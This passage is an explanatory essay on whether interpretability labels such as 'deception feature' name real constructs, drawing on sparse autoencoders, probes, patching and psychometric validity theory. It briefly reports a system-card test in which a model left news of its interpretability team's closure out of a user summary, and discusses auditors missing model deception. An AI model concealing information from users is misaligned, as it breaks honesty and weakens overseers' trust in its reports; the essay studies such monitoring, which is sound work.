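# Do interpretability labels for neural network components name stable constructs?

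## What does a label claim about a part of a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program does its task well. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for every possible next token. The text passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the network holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Developers design the training process but not the computation it produces, and they mostly do not know how that computation works.

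Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies trained neural networks by taking them apart and describing what the parts do. Researchers often isolate a part, study it, and give it a name, such as "induction head", "plural nouns feature" or "deception feature". The name is a label, and the part it refers to is a component. Two researchers who both write "deception feature" may be talking about different things, and it is possible that neither has found anything to do with deception.

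### Components

The smallest component that usually gets a label is the neuron. In a language model, a neuron is one number in the middle step of a layer's feed-forward network, the sub-network that processes each token's activations separately. It is a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, passed through a simple nonlinear function, and the neuron "fires" when the result is positive. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples of neuron labels. An investigator (or another language model) reads the text fragments on which the neuron is most active, notices that they all come from contracts, and writes down "legal clauses". Many neurons have no good short label because they are polysemantic, which means that they fire on several unrelated kinds of text, such as contracts, Korean surnames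 and cake recipes.

An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns a weight to each earlier token and copies over a mixture of their information in those proportions. Some heads put nearly all the weight on the token immediately before. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that came next. If a text has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", the head makes "Dalloway" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears.

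The amount of a direction present in a model's activations is a weighted sum of those activations. For example, if a model has only two activations per token, the amount of the direction (0.6, 0.8) present in the activations (3, 1) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. For the activations (4, −3), it is zero. Real models have thousands of activations per token. According to the linear representation hypothesis, they represent concepts as directions, so that a larger amount of a direction means its concept is more strongly present, and they combine concepts by adding the directions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) accept a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are represented this way, but report that the strong version, that all concepts are, is false for some models. The related superposition hypothesis holds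 that a network can represent more concepts than it has activations by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other, provided that few concepts are present at once.

If concepts are directions, someone has to find the directions. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature activations f₁, f₂, and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original from a learned dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, and so on:

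x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant. Training pushes down the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total size of the feature activations, and the penalty is what keeps most of them at zero. Each dictionary item, with its direction and its activation level, is a feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the company Anthropic. On an average token fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and even in photographs.

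Nothing in that training objective rewards features that a person can name. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make this point about SAEs in general, noting that unreadable directions would satisfy the objective equally well, so a person or an automated system has to inspect the features after training and name them.

### Reading a component and changing it

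A probe starts instead with a concept that the investigator already has in mind. The investigator collects examples with and without the concept, records the model's activations on each, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier is linear, its weights are a direction. Deception is a popular target. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) lists pairs of instructions for training deception probes, including one that begins "Pretend you're an honest person" and a counterpart that replaces "honest" with "dishonest". An investigator can give a model the same statements under both instructions and train a probe to tell the resulting activations apart. Success shows that the activations carry information associated with the concept, but not whether the model uses that information. Sharkey and colleagues count this as one of the two main difficulties with probing,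 along with getting suitable examples.

Researchers test whether a model uses a component by interfering with it. In ablation, they remove the component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero, and check what the model can no longer do. If the model stops predicting "Dalloway" after the second "Mrs" when the induction head is ablated, the head was contributing to that prediction.

Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. Sharkey and colleagues use the prompts "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". If inserting one component's activation from the Italy run into the France run moves the answer from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component matters to the difference between the two answers. Patching does not detect what the two prompts have in common, so it would miss a component that carries the information "the answer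 is a city".

In steering, researchers turn a component up or down and observe how the output changes. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal activation, Claude started to identify itself as the bridge. For an SAE feature with direction d, the cleanest method is to add (f′ − f)d to the original activations, where f is the feature's natural level and f′ the chosen one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, explains that replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction would also discard everything the SAE failed to capture, so researchers could not tell the effect of the edit from the effect of the loss.

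Another feature in Claude 3 Sonnet illustrates why a label needs evidence from both reading a feature's activity and interfering with it. Templeton and colleagues found that the feature was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but inactive on the same misspelling in ordinary English. They concluded that it represents errors in code. They also noted that this evidence showed only what activates the feature, not what effect it has, so they steered the model with it. When they set the feature to three times its maximum activation, the model invented an error message for a correct program. When they set it to a large negative value, the model predicted the output of a faulty program as though the fault were absent. "Code error" therefore has an input-side meaning (active on faulty code) and an output-side meaning (makes the model act as if code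 were faulty), with some evidence for each in this example. A reader cannot tell from the label alone which of the two its author checked.

### A feature called "deception"

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on the middle layer of a chatbot. The twenty texts that most strongly activate feature 4217 all involve lying. They include an embezzler's letter to the auditors, a husband explaining away a hotel receipt, a spy rehearsing a cover story and a news report about false testimony. The researcher, or a language model doing the job automatically, labels the feature "deception".

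Real labels look much like this one. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a study of strategic lying by language models, uses automatically labelled features such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) uses a close relative of the SAE and lists "deception and perception", "confidentiality and secrecy" and several features all labelled "reveal".

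A researcher may label a component "deception" only as shorthand for "active on texts like these twenty". That is a weak claim and probably true. But people who read the word in a table or a safety report will take it to mean more.

They will expect the feature to respond to deception and to stay quiet on things that merely resemble it. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from psychology, under which a language model deceives when it deliberately conceals or fabricates factual information to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. By that definition, a novelist who writes a convincing liar is not deceiving anyone, and neither is a sarcastic speaker who wants the listener to notice the falsehood, or a person who is honestly mistaken. In a text, all of these can look like deception. The twenty texts don't show whether feature 4217 distinguishes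 them from deception, because the researcher never checked whether it was also active on fiction, sarcasm or honest error. It could just as well track secrecy, accusation, betrayal or the vocabulary of guilt. The twenty texts also don't show how much deception the feature misses. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had more trouble with this question, because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of texts about a concept.

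They will also expect the model to use the feature when it deceives. But all twenty texts were things the model read, and a model that processes a story about a liar is not lying. Templeton and colleagues, who also found deception-related features, warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A test would have to find a case where the model lies, check whether feature 4217 is active, and then ablate the feature to see whether the lie goes away. Such tests exist for simpler labels. Šekrst and Geld recount an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, suppressed a "Texas" feature and substituted a "California" one. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A single word in the answer can refute a prediction based on the "Texas" label. It is less clear what word could do so for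 "deception", and anyone testing that label must first decide what the model ought to do differently.

Finally, they will expect another method to find the same thing. If the chatbot contains a component for deception, then a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions should have a direction close to that of feature 4217. If it doesn't, either one of the two labels is wrong, or the word "deception" covers two things and each method has found one of them.

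### Three questions about convergence

The question of whether labels converge combines three separate questions about these expectations, and an experiment can answer one without answering the others.

*Do different methods give one component the same label?* One labeller might read the texts that activate feature 4217 and write "deception", while another looks at which words become more likely when the feature is turned up and writes "courtroom language". Comparing their labels requires judging when two labels mean the same thing. "Dishonesty" is presumably close enough to "deception", but "secrecy" is a harder case.

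*Do different methods, given one label, find the same component?* Here the researcher starts with the label and looks for the component it names, using a probe, an SAE and patching. The methods agree if they find the same direction, or at least components that have the same effects when changed. Sharkey and colleagues draw a similar distinction between reverse engineering, which looks for the roles of given components, and concept-based interpretability, which looks for components that fill given roles. The two approaches use different data and can fail in different ways.

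*Does the labelled thing reappear in another training run or model?* Training starts from random numbers, so a second SAE will not have the same feature at number 4217 even if it has learned an identical dictionary. Researchers have to match features by their directions or by the texts that activate them. If they retrained only the SAE and a feature has no match, that casts doubt on the SAE, because the chatbot has not changed. If they retrained the chatbot, the SAE may be fine and the two chatbots may work differently.

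Agreement between labellers, recurrence of a feature across dictionaries, and accuracy of its label are logically independent. Two labellers who read the same twenty texts could agree on "deception" and both be wrong for the same reason. A feature could also recur in every trained dictionary and be mislabelled each time, which is why Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that recurrence alone does not validate a feature's meaning. A feature that appears in only one dictionary could still have an accurate label.

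The label "deception" is supposed to name what psychologists call a construct. A construct is a property or capacity that nobody observes directly, such as anxiety in a person or deceptiveness in a language model. Researchers infer it from test results, and construct validity is the extent to which the evidence supports reading those results as measurements of the intended construct.

The inference matters because people already use model internals to support claims about what models are doing. Anthropic used SAE features, among other tools, in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists analyses of model internals under the reliability of its alignment assessment. The blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a test in which Anthropic gave an earlier model fake search results about the closure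 of its interpretability team. The model left the news out of its summary for the user, and the post quotes Anthropic's analysis that the model "internally regarded" the omission as a form of concealment or deception.

Any claim of that form has to connect numbers to the word "deception". When a label makes the connection, the argument is that feature 4217 was active, feature 4217 represents deception, and therefore the model was deceiving someone, or at least considering it. The first premise is a measurement that anyone with access to the model can repeat. The second is the label, which in the invented case rests on twenty texts. If the label is wrong, an auditor may report a model as deceptive when it was only summarising a spy novel. Missing real deception is probably the more dangerous error. Šekrst and Geld worry about this error with a newer method that turns activations into English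 sentences, because a regulator who treats such sentences as testimony may conclude from their absence that the model did nothing wrong. Similarly, an auditor who finds feature 4217 inactive during a suspicious conversation may conclude that the model was honest, when the feature never had anything to do with the model's own lies.

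## How do components get their names?

An auditor who reports that a "deception" feature was active relies on the judgment of whoever named it. Researchers name components using several procedures, each of which produces an observation, such as a list of texts or a drop in accuracy. The researcher then chooses a name that covers more than what was observed.

### The induction score

An attention head is called an induction head if it passes a test on random text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, chose the word "induction" by analogy with inductive reasoning, here the inference that if B followed A earlier in a text, B will probably follow A again. In an earlier paper on very small models, they had used the name loosely for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Larger models were too complicated for the same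 kind of analysis, so they switched to a definition that anyone can test by running the model on a repeated sequence of random tokens. On such a sequence, an induction head must attend to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must make that token more likely to come next (copying). *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) explains that random tokens keep the ordinary statistics of language out of the result, whereas in a real novel a model might predict "Dalloway" after "Mrs" for many other reasons.

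Take the sequence "lamp river seven cold lamp river seven cold", with one token per word. When the model reaches the second "lamp", at position 5, an induction head should attend to position 2, "river", because "river" came after "lamp" the first time. Here are the targets for three tokens of the second copy, with invented attention weights for one head:

| Current token | Token the head should attend to | Weight the head puts on it |
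|---|---|---|
| lamp (position 5) | river (position 2) | 0.9 |
| river (position 6) | seven (position 3) | 0.8 |
| seven (position 7) | cold (position 4) | 0.7 |

The induction score is the average of the weights, (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.8. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give the general formula for a sequence of N tokens that appears twice:

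I = 1/(N − 1) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

where a(i, j) is the attention weight from token i to token j. For the second "lamp", i − N + 1 is 5 − 4 + 1 = 2. The sum stops before the final "cold" because the first copy has nothing after that word.

A head that attends to the first "lamp" when it reaches the second one detects the repetition but scores zero, because the target is the token after the first "lamp". A head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far would score about 0.17 here, which is too high for a head that does nothing in particular. Longer sequences solve this problem, and Bajaj and colleagues use 1,000 tokens. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small models and found that the best head in each scored between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with an expected score of about 0.011 for a random head.

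Nobody would dispute calling a head that scores 0.978 an induction head, but scores vary widely, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts every head above 0.3. By that rule, about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, or roughly 30, would qualify, according to the scores in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applies a stricter rule to a later model in the same family, requiring a head to be in the top 5% for both prefix matching and copying. Only seven of 1,024 heads pass, though two or three would pass by chance if the two scores were unrelated. Under a percentile rule, some heads will be in the top 5% on each score even in a network where no head does any meaningful prefix matching.

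Researchers disagree on whether a head must copy to count as an induction head. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism* drops this requirement, and *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) defends that choice with an earlier pruning experiment, in which a model's ability to copy declined almost linearly as researchers removed its heads. If nearly every head copies a little, a copying test cannot pick out the induction heads. But a head that attends to the right token without promoting it does not do what Olsson and colleagues described, so it counts as an induction head only if copying is not required.

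In every version of the test, the researcher names a head for its behaviour on random tokens and then uses that name for the same head on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues were careful about this step, keeping the definition narrow and arguing separately for the claim that induction heads drive in-context learning (a model's improvement at prediction as it sees more of a text). The test can also miss heads. Olsson and colleagues report that without a special token marking the start of the sequence, some heads that did prefix matching on real text got abnormally low scores.

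### Labels written by language models

A dictionary of 34 million features is far too big for researchers to build a test for each one. The usual solution is to have a language model write the labels. Feldhus and Kopf trace this method to Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2023 had GPT-4 label each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The researcher runs the model being studied over a large collection of texts and records how active the component is on each. A language model then receives the texts with the highest activations and writes a short description of what they have in common. Finally, the researcher scores the description on texts that the language model has not seen.

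The basic method has changed less than the components being labelled and the models that label them. Feldhus and Kopf report that by 2025 research had shifted from neurons towards SAE features, with labellers such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1 70B. Some newer methods produce several labels for one component, or also take its effects on the output into account. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a Barclays study of how AI agents decide to use software tools, Tatsat and Shater (2026) still have a language model summarise the most activating texts, though only for a few features they had already selected by other means.

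A component's label can depend heavily on the texts used to produce it. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on the language model BERT in which human annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the texts came from. They also point out that people can find plausible descriptions for arbitrarily chosen directions. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a component means anything, so researchers score labels on new texts.

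The detection score is the easiest to compute by hand. A judge, normally another language model, sees the label "deception" and ten new texts, and must say on which of them feature 4217 is active. The judge does not see the activations. In this invented test the feature is active on five texts:

| Text | Is the feature active? | Judge's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A son lies about his exam results | yes | yes |
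| A dealer winds back a car's mileage | yes | yes |
| A witness changes her story | yes | yes |
| A double agent meets his handler | yes | yes |
| A company seals its merger papers | yes | **no** |
| A magician performs a card trick | no | **yes** |
| A player bluffs at poker | no | **yes** |
| A student misremembers a date | no | no |
| A recipe for leek soup | no | no |
| A football report | no | no |

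The judge is right about seven texts out of ten, so the detection score is 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The mistakes are more informative than the score. The feature activates on the merger papers, which suggests that it has something to do with secrecy. It doesn't activate on the magician or the poker player, which suggests that it does not respond to trickery in general.

The score also depends on the inactive texts. If the researcher replaced the magician and the poker player with two more recipes, the judge would probably get nine out of ten with the label and feature unchanged. The label "crime" might then do about as well. Using equal numbers of active and inactive texts also inflates the score, since most features are inactive most of the time. The judge wrongly said yes to two of the five inactive texts. At that rate, if the feature were active on one text in a thousand,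 the judge would wrongly flag about 400 inactive texts for every active text in the sample.

Fuzzing applies the same test to individual words. The judge sees texts with some words highlighted and decides whether the feature is active on those words. A label that fits whole documents but not particular words can do well on detection and badly on fuzzing.

Simulation, the method Bills and colleagues used, is more demanding. A language model uses the label to predict how active the component will be on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had a label that scored 0.8 or more. Feldhus and Kopf warn that even a high score is hard to interpret, because the simulating model may just be good at guessing patterns.

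All three scores test only the input-side meaning of a label.

### Labels from the tokens a component promotes

Researchers can also name a component from its effect on the model's output instead of from the texts. At the end of a language model, each possible next token has its own list of weights, and the model scores a token by multiplying those weights by the final activations and adding up the results. A researcher can replace the activations with the component's direction and do the same calculation. In an invented example with only two activations, the component's direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the token "guilty" has weights (1, 2), its score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. If "soup" has weights (2, −1.5), its score is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0. The researcher scores every token in the vocabulary this way and names the component after the highest-scoring ones. If feature 4217 promotes "guilty",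 "testified" and "verdict", a sensible label is "courtroom language".

Here researchers observe only a list of tokens, and when they name the component after that list, they add the claim that its function is to promote those tokens. As Sharkey and colleagues note, the list shows only the component's direct effect on the output. A component in an early layer may matter mainly because later layers use what it writes, and the top of its list may then be gibberish.

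A related method names attention heads. Feldhus and Kopf describe work by Elhelo and Geva (2025), who calculate from a head's weights alone which output tokens it promotes for each input token. Elhelo and Geva can then check how strongly the head maps countries to their capitals, or words to their opposites. They supply the list of relations themselves, so a head that implements a relation outside the list would not get the right name.

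### Probes

A researcher who trains a probe has chosen the name before looking at the network. Tatsat and Shater wanted to detect, just before an AI agent acts, whether the next step calls for a tool (an outside function such as a market-data lookup). They took recorded tasks from a dataset published by the chip company NVIDIA, cut each one off before a decision, and marked the step "tool needed" if the correct next action in the dataset was a tool call. They ran two models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, on the shortened records, averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens and turned them into SAE feature activations. Finally they trained a linear classifier, which computes the probability that a tool is needed as

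p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

where z is the list of feature activations and w·z is their weighted sum. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for the steps marked "tool needed" and low for the others. The researcher then gives the direction w the name "tool needed".

The researcher observes that the classifier can separate two sets of examples, including some that it did not see in training. The name adds the claim that the sets differ in the intended concept and not in something that happens to go with it. For their second probe, which was for risk, Tatsat and Shater used groups of keywords to sort tool calls into low, medium and high risk, with authentication and outgoing messages among the high-risk actions. A direction named "high risk" on this basis is primarily a direction for tool calls that match the keywords. It may also track danger more generally, but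 showing that requires evidence from dangerous calls that match none of them.

A probe can also succeed when there is nothing to find, because real models have thousands of activations and some combination of them will often separate a small set of examples by chance. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* guards against this by retraining each probe 20 times with the answers shuffled among the examples, then comparing the real probe with the average of the shuffled ones. This rules out luck, but it doesn't show that the probe has the right name. If every dishonest example in a training set is also longer than every honest one, a probe that detects length will easily beat the shuffled probes, even if it is labeled a dishonesty probe.

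### Names from interventions

The same study, which is about sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong), also names components by intervention. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with and without a user stating a wrong answer, and kept the questions on which the model switched to the user's answer. They then patched each attention head's output from the run without the user's opinion into the run with it. They called the heads that moved the answer back towards the correct one "opinion heads". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching the top four together cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

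Replacing these heads' outputs restores the right answer. "Opinion head" is one explanation, but the researchers needed three further experiments to reach a much more specific one. The heads might have been induction heads that copied the answer the user mentioned, so the researchers computed both induction scores, and none of the top ten opinion heads passed on both. The same heads also mattered when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words. In the third experiment, moving an opinion head's output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the old question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as moving the output of a head that retrieves answers. The researchers concluded that an opinion head mostly carries a reference to the user's preferred answer, which later heads have to look up.

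Ablation would be a cruder basis for the name, because it removes everything the head does, not just the part that depends on the user's opinion. If an attention head has several functions and a researcher measures only one, the researcher will name the head after that one. The measured behaviour may also depend on many parts at once. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the best induction head from the small model Pythia-70M lowered performance on a copying test by 1.41 points, but removing the feed-forward network in the same layer lowered it by 2.16, even though researchers don't call that network an induction component.

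Attention-based and intervention-based scores tend to agree, but only loosely. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) calculated both for heads that copy tokens and found a significant correlation with a lot of scatter. A researcher who takes the top ten heads from each ranking should expect the two lists to overlap only partly.

### Starting from the component or from the concept

Automated description and token lists are component-first methods, in which the researcher starts with a component and guesses which word describes it. Probes and interventions are concept-first, since the researcher starts with the word and looks for a component that fits. The induction score has been both. Olsson and colleagues first came across induction heads in small models, then turned their observations into a test for finding more.

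Errors in component-first naming tend to be in the label. A language model given twenty texts and asked for a description will write one even if the texts have nothing important in common. Feldhus and Kopf report that such labels are often too broad, and that the same prompt can produce different labels. Sharkey and colleagues add that people tend to read their own concepts into a network that may be using unfamiliar ones. The component might have no short description in any human language, and the procedure has no natural way to report this unless a low score leads the researcher to discard the label.

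In concept-first naming, the choice of component is the weak point. Some direction will separate the examples best and some head will have the largest effect, so the search nearly always returns a component. The experiment contains only examples of the concept and its opposite, so the researcher never sees what else that component responds to. Sharkey and colleagues also point out that a probe can find only concepts that someone thought to look for and defined well enough to collect examples of. If a model represented dishonesty as two separate concepts, say lies that a user could check and lies that a user could not, a single "deception" probe would merge them with no sign that it had done so.

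The two kinds of mistake call for different checks. A component-first label needs testing on new texts that nearly fit it, like the magician and the poker player, while checking a concept-first component means searching ordinary text for everything else that activates it. Tatsat and Shater partly combine the two naming methods. They rank SAE features by how well they separate the examples, then have a language model label a few of the top ones. They also set highly ranked features to zero, but they rerun only the probe, not the model's own decision. They say this shows what the probe depends on, and that they have not established whether the features control the model's tool use.

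### Labellers on functions with known descriptions

Nobody has the correct label for a real feature, so a labeller's answer can't be compared with it. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using more than 2,000 artificial functions whose descriptions are known. Some are mathematical formulas, some transform strings of letters, and some map countries to capitals. Others imitate neurons that respond to a concept. To build these, the researchers had a language model, Vicuna-13B, judge whether a word was associated with a concept such as "plants and botany", and used its probability of answering yes as the neuron's activation. The imitation worked well, with an average activation of 0.85 for words that people had listed for a concept and 0.08 for words from other concepts.

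Language models wrote the labels in three set-ups. In the first, the model wrote a description from a fixed list of example words, two related to the concept and eight unrelated. In the second, it worked as an agent, choosing its own words to test and revising its description as results came in. In the third, it started with the fixed examples and then ran its own tests. To score each description, a separate model used it to pick which of three words the function would respond to, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

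GPT-4, the best labeller in the study, scored 0.56 on the imitation neurons when it had to choose all its own words, and 0.89 when it received the examples, with or without further tests. Without examples, it began with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a neuron for arachnids or for the *New York Times*. On the factual mappings, it scored highest with both examples and tests, at 0.92, compared with 0.74 with examples alone. The best agent failed to adequately describe 48% of all the functions.

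Its near misses resemble the problems with real labels. For a neuron whose concept was road transport, GPT-4 wrote "ground transportation vehicles", which would include trains, although "train" had scored only 0.13 in GPT-4's own tests, against 0.98 for "car". Labellers also tended to miss local exceptions, as in a function that gives the capital of every country except those in South America. Results also depended heavily on the scoring method. On the string functions, GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.82 when a model matched them to examples, but GPT-4's code for the same functions reproduced their outputs only 23% of the time.

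These success rates are three years old, and current models would presumably do better, but FIND still shows that a labeller can write a fluent, reasonable description of a function and be wrong, even when a short correct description exists. FIND doesn't measure how often real components have a short correct description, because Schwettmann and colleagues wrote the descriptions first and built the functions to fit them. Their imitation neurons also respond to single words, outside any sentence, and have no effect on a larger network, so a good score on them shows only skill at writing input-side labels.

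## What does construct validity require of a label?

Schwettmann and colleagues knew the correct descriptions of their artificial functions, but nobody knows the correct description of a "deception" feature in a real chatbot. Psychologists have the same problem with anxiety and intelligence, and since the 1950s they have argued about what evidence can substitute for a known answer.

### A construct and its network

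The simplest way to check a psychological test is to compare its scores with the outcome it is meant to predict, called the criterion. For example, an employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks wants to know whether people with high scores become good workers. The usual statistic is the correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. But a test of anxiety has no such criterion, because a psychiatrist's opinion of how anxious someone is may be no better than the test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to validate a test without a criterion.

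In their main example, test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. A psychologist can use this correlation to predict sweating without interpreting it, but has to interpret it to claim that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students might sweat too. The psychologist therefore checks what else X correlates with, and finds a correlation of 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense the person is, and 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the person's thinking. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, although the ambition theory would predict one. Each result has several possible explanations, but of the two theories, only the anxiety theory fits them all.

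Cronbach and Meehl call a theory that generates such predictions a nomological network. It is a set of laws, exact or statistical, that connect constructs to each other, constructs to observations, and observations to each other. The network gives a construct its meaning. On this view, learning what anxiety is means learning which laws it appears in, and at least some of those laws must involve something observable.

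A very small network for deception in a language model might contain three laws:

- A model that has a reason to mislead the user, such as an instruction to hide a discount, deceives more often than the same model without one.
- A model that deceives represents its own statement as false.
- Fiction, sarcasm and honest error are not deception, however many false sentences they contain.

If feature 4217 measures the model's deception, it should be more active when the model is instructed to hide the discount and when a good probe for falsehood classifies the model's statement as false. It should be inactive while the model writes a short story. If the feature measures secrecy instead, the predictions would be different, for instance about a model that openly refuses to reveal a password.

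In the invented detection test, the judge relied on the label "deception" and expected feature 4217 to be active on a magician and a poker player but inactive on a company that sealed its merger papers. The opposite happened. Cronbach and Meehl distinguish three explanations for a failed prediction like this. The test may not measure the construct, so that the feature tracks something else, such as secrecy. The nomological network may be wrong. Perhaps a card trick isn't deception, because the audience has agreed to be fooled. Or the experiment may be faulty, for instance if the merger text also mentioned a false statement to the press.

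The ten results don't settle which explanation is correct. A researcher could rename the feature "serious concealment", which fits all ten texts, but someone who has already seen ten results can nearly always find a name that fits them. Cronbach and Meehl require new data for any revised interpretation.

Two researchers also have to share a nomological network before they can agree about the evidence. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Results that convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Similarly, researchers who disagree about whether a poker bluff is deception will disagree about whether "deception" is the right label for feature 4217, even if they accept the same measurements.

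The human judgment behind a label can also be corrected. People first told hot from cold by touch. Mercury thermometer readings roughly matched touch, were the same for different observers, and led to simpler laws, such as the nearly linear relation between the mercury reading and the pressure of a gas, so people now trust the thermometer over their skin. An SAE feature could, in principle, correct a human reader's idea of deception in the same way, but it would first need a similar record of successful predictions. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychology's constructs were vague because the networks of laws that defined them were vague. The network for deception in language models is probably vaguer still, since researchers do not agree on whether a model has beliefs that its statements could contradict.

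### When the method matters more than the trait

Correlations can also come from the measurement method. Two questionnaires may correlate only because some people tick "yes" to everything. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore treat every test as a combination of a method and the trait the researcher wants to measure.

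One of their examples is an experiment that measured hunger and thirst in rats with two devices, an obstruction box and an activity wheel. When measured with the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as closely as each correlated with itself on a retest (0.83 and 0.92). Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured with the box. Much of the wheel score evidently came from something specific to the wheel, perhaps how readily each rat runs, rather than from hunger or thirst.

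Campbell and Fiske describe reliability and validity as regions of one scale. Reliability is agreement between two measurements of the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between measurements by methods as different as possible. Agreement between two SAEs that differ only in their random initialization is near the reliability end. Agreement between an SAE and a probe is closer to validity, but the two methods are not entirely independent because both look for directions in the same activations.

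To separate trait from method, a researcher needs at least two of each. Suppose that the traits are deception and fiction, and that the methods are a probe and an SAE feature. All four measures score the same 200 texts, the probes by the probability they assign and the features by their average activation. The correlations below are invented:

| | Probe, deception | Probe, fiction | SAE, deception | SAE, fiction |
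|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, deception | – | | | |
| Probe, fiction | 0.60 | – | | |
| SAE, deception | 0.55 | 0.20 | – | |
| SAE, fiction | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | – |

A researcher who reported only that the two deception measures correlate 0.55 could present this as agreement between methods. Campbell and Fiske would make four checks:

| Check | Numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do two methods agree about the same trait at all? | 0.55 against 0 | pass |
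| Do they agree more about the same trait than about different traits? | 0.55 against 0.20 | pass |
| Does a measure agree more with another method's measure of its trait than with its own method's measure of a different trait? | 0.55 against 0.60 | **fail** |
| Do the traits show the same pattern of correlations whatever the method? | needs at least three traits | not applicable |

The two measures of deception correlate 0.55, well above the 0.14 that two unrelated measures would rarely exceed on 200 texts. But the deception probe correlates more strongly, at 0.60, with a probe for fiction. A real association between deception and fiction in these texts, for instance if many are spy novels, does not fully explain the 0.60, because it should appear whichever methods the researcher uses, and across methods the two traits correlate only 0.20. Using the same method raises the correlation by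 0.40 from that baseline, while measuring the same trait raises it by 0.35, so the method contributes more than the trait. Perhaps both probes respond to the length of a text and both SAE features to quoted speech.

In this example, the label "deception" fails a standard that many psychological tests also failed. Campbell and Fiske say that trait should "ideally" outweigh method, but they found that this was rarely true of published tests. Their best personality data came from 124 students of clinical psychology who rated themselves and their teammates on 22 traits. Even for the traits with the best record, such as assertiveness and talkativeness, self-ratings correlated only 0.31 to 0.46 with teammates' ratings. The invented 0.55 is well above 0.20, so the two deception measures share something that they don't share with fiction. That could justify further research on the label, but an auditor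 who needs to distinguish lies from fiction should not rely on either score.

Passing would also have shown less than it seems to. Campbell and Fiske point out that researchers can show that a trait differs from the others in their matrix, but not from all other traits. For example, a measure might distinguish deception from fiction but not from secrecy.

### Correcting for random error

Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them, so 0.55 may understate how closely the two deception measures are related. The correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation would be without that error:

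r_corrected = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

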